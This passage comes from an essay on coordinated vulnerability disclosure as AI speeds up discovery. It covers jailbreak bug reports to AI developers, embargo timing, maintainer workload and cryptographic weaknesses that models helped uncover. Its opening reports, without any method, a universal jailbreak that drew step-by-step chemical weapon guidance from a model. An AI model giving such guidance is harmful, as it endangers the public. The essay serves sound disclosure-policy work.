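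Giving researchers an email address for reports may not be enough to get them a useful response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The essay suggests that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, since a record that the company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't show that it explains any particular company's silence.

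Gleave writes that developers dispute how severe a finding is and decide for themselves when to act, even when the report comes from FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of them. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their grading rubrics now and allow appeals to an independent expert. They would like a clearinghouse to take over the grading later. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. The participating companies would pay for the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need protection against a funder that disliked its grades.

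### When AI finds bugs faster than people fix them

The older customs now work less well even for ordinary software. An embargo makes sense if few other people are likely to find the same flaw before it ends, but AI systems that search code make it more likely that others will. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that somebody else finds a particular flaw. Over a 90-day embargo, the chance is about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to about 60%, and even a 30-day embargo carries a 26% risk.

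In November 2026, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines for flaws its models find in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027.

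Open-source software provides a further argument for short embargoes. The fix is usually public as soon as a maintainer adds it to the code, which may be days before users receive an update. Attackers can sometimes work backward from a fix to the flaw, as Anthropic notes in explaining why it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. Long before AI tools could find flaws this way, the private mailing list that Linux distributors use to share unpublished flaws had limited embargoes to about two weeks.

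The people who write the fixes are often volunteers, though, and the AI tools that make rediscovery likely also increase the number of reports they receive. Anthropic acknowledges on its public dashboard of findings that maintainers are receiving more security reports than before, and says it takes their workload into account when it contacts them. A maintainer with 40 reports to handle in 30 days can't necessarily work faster because the deadline is shorter. If the deadline passes without a fix, both users and attackers learn about a vulnerability that users can't patch.

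In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the open-source company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust. That is a good argument against letting software send reports and publish them on a timer, but the risk that someone else will find the flaw still grows, whether or not the maintainers have had time to respond. Finders could reduce this conflict by confirming that a flaw is real and preparing a tested fix to send with the report, before the deadline starts running. The 2010 and 2022 studies of deadlines are weak evidence about this situation because they covered companies and flaws from before AI produced reports in bulk.

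### Cryptographic findings

Disclosure is hardest in cryptography, because no single company can issue the fix. A weakness in a widely used method may affect browsers, bank cards and government systems, and replacing the method everywhere can take years.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the US government about weaknesses their models had helped uncover, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping others develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team in contact with the agency, but the companies did not announce a pause.

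Days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers of AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, one of which described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack didn't break the current US standards. Publication let outside experts check the result and plan for improvements to the attack. For the restricted findings, outsiders have to rely on the companies and the officials they informed. How reassuring "no immediate threat" is depends on which attacker they have in mind, since a weakness that takes a national intelligence agency a year to exploit poses a different threat from one that a criminal could use next month. Companies can usually describe the resources an attacker would need in broad terms without revealing the method.

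The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Anthropic shortened its deadlines for software flaws in November for much the same reason. In cryptography, the risk of rediscovery is also a reason to give early warning to the people who must replace the vulnerable systems, but there are so many of them that warning them all would amount to telling the public.
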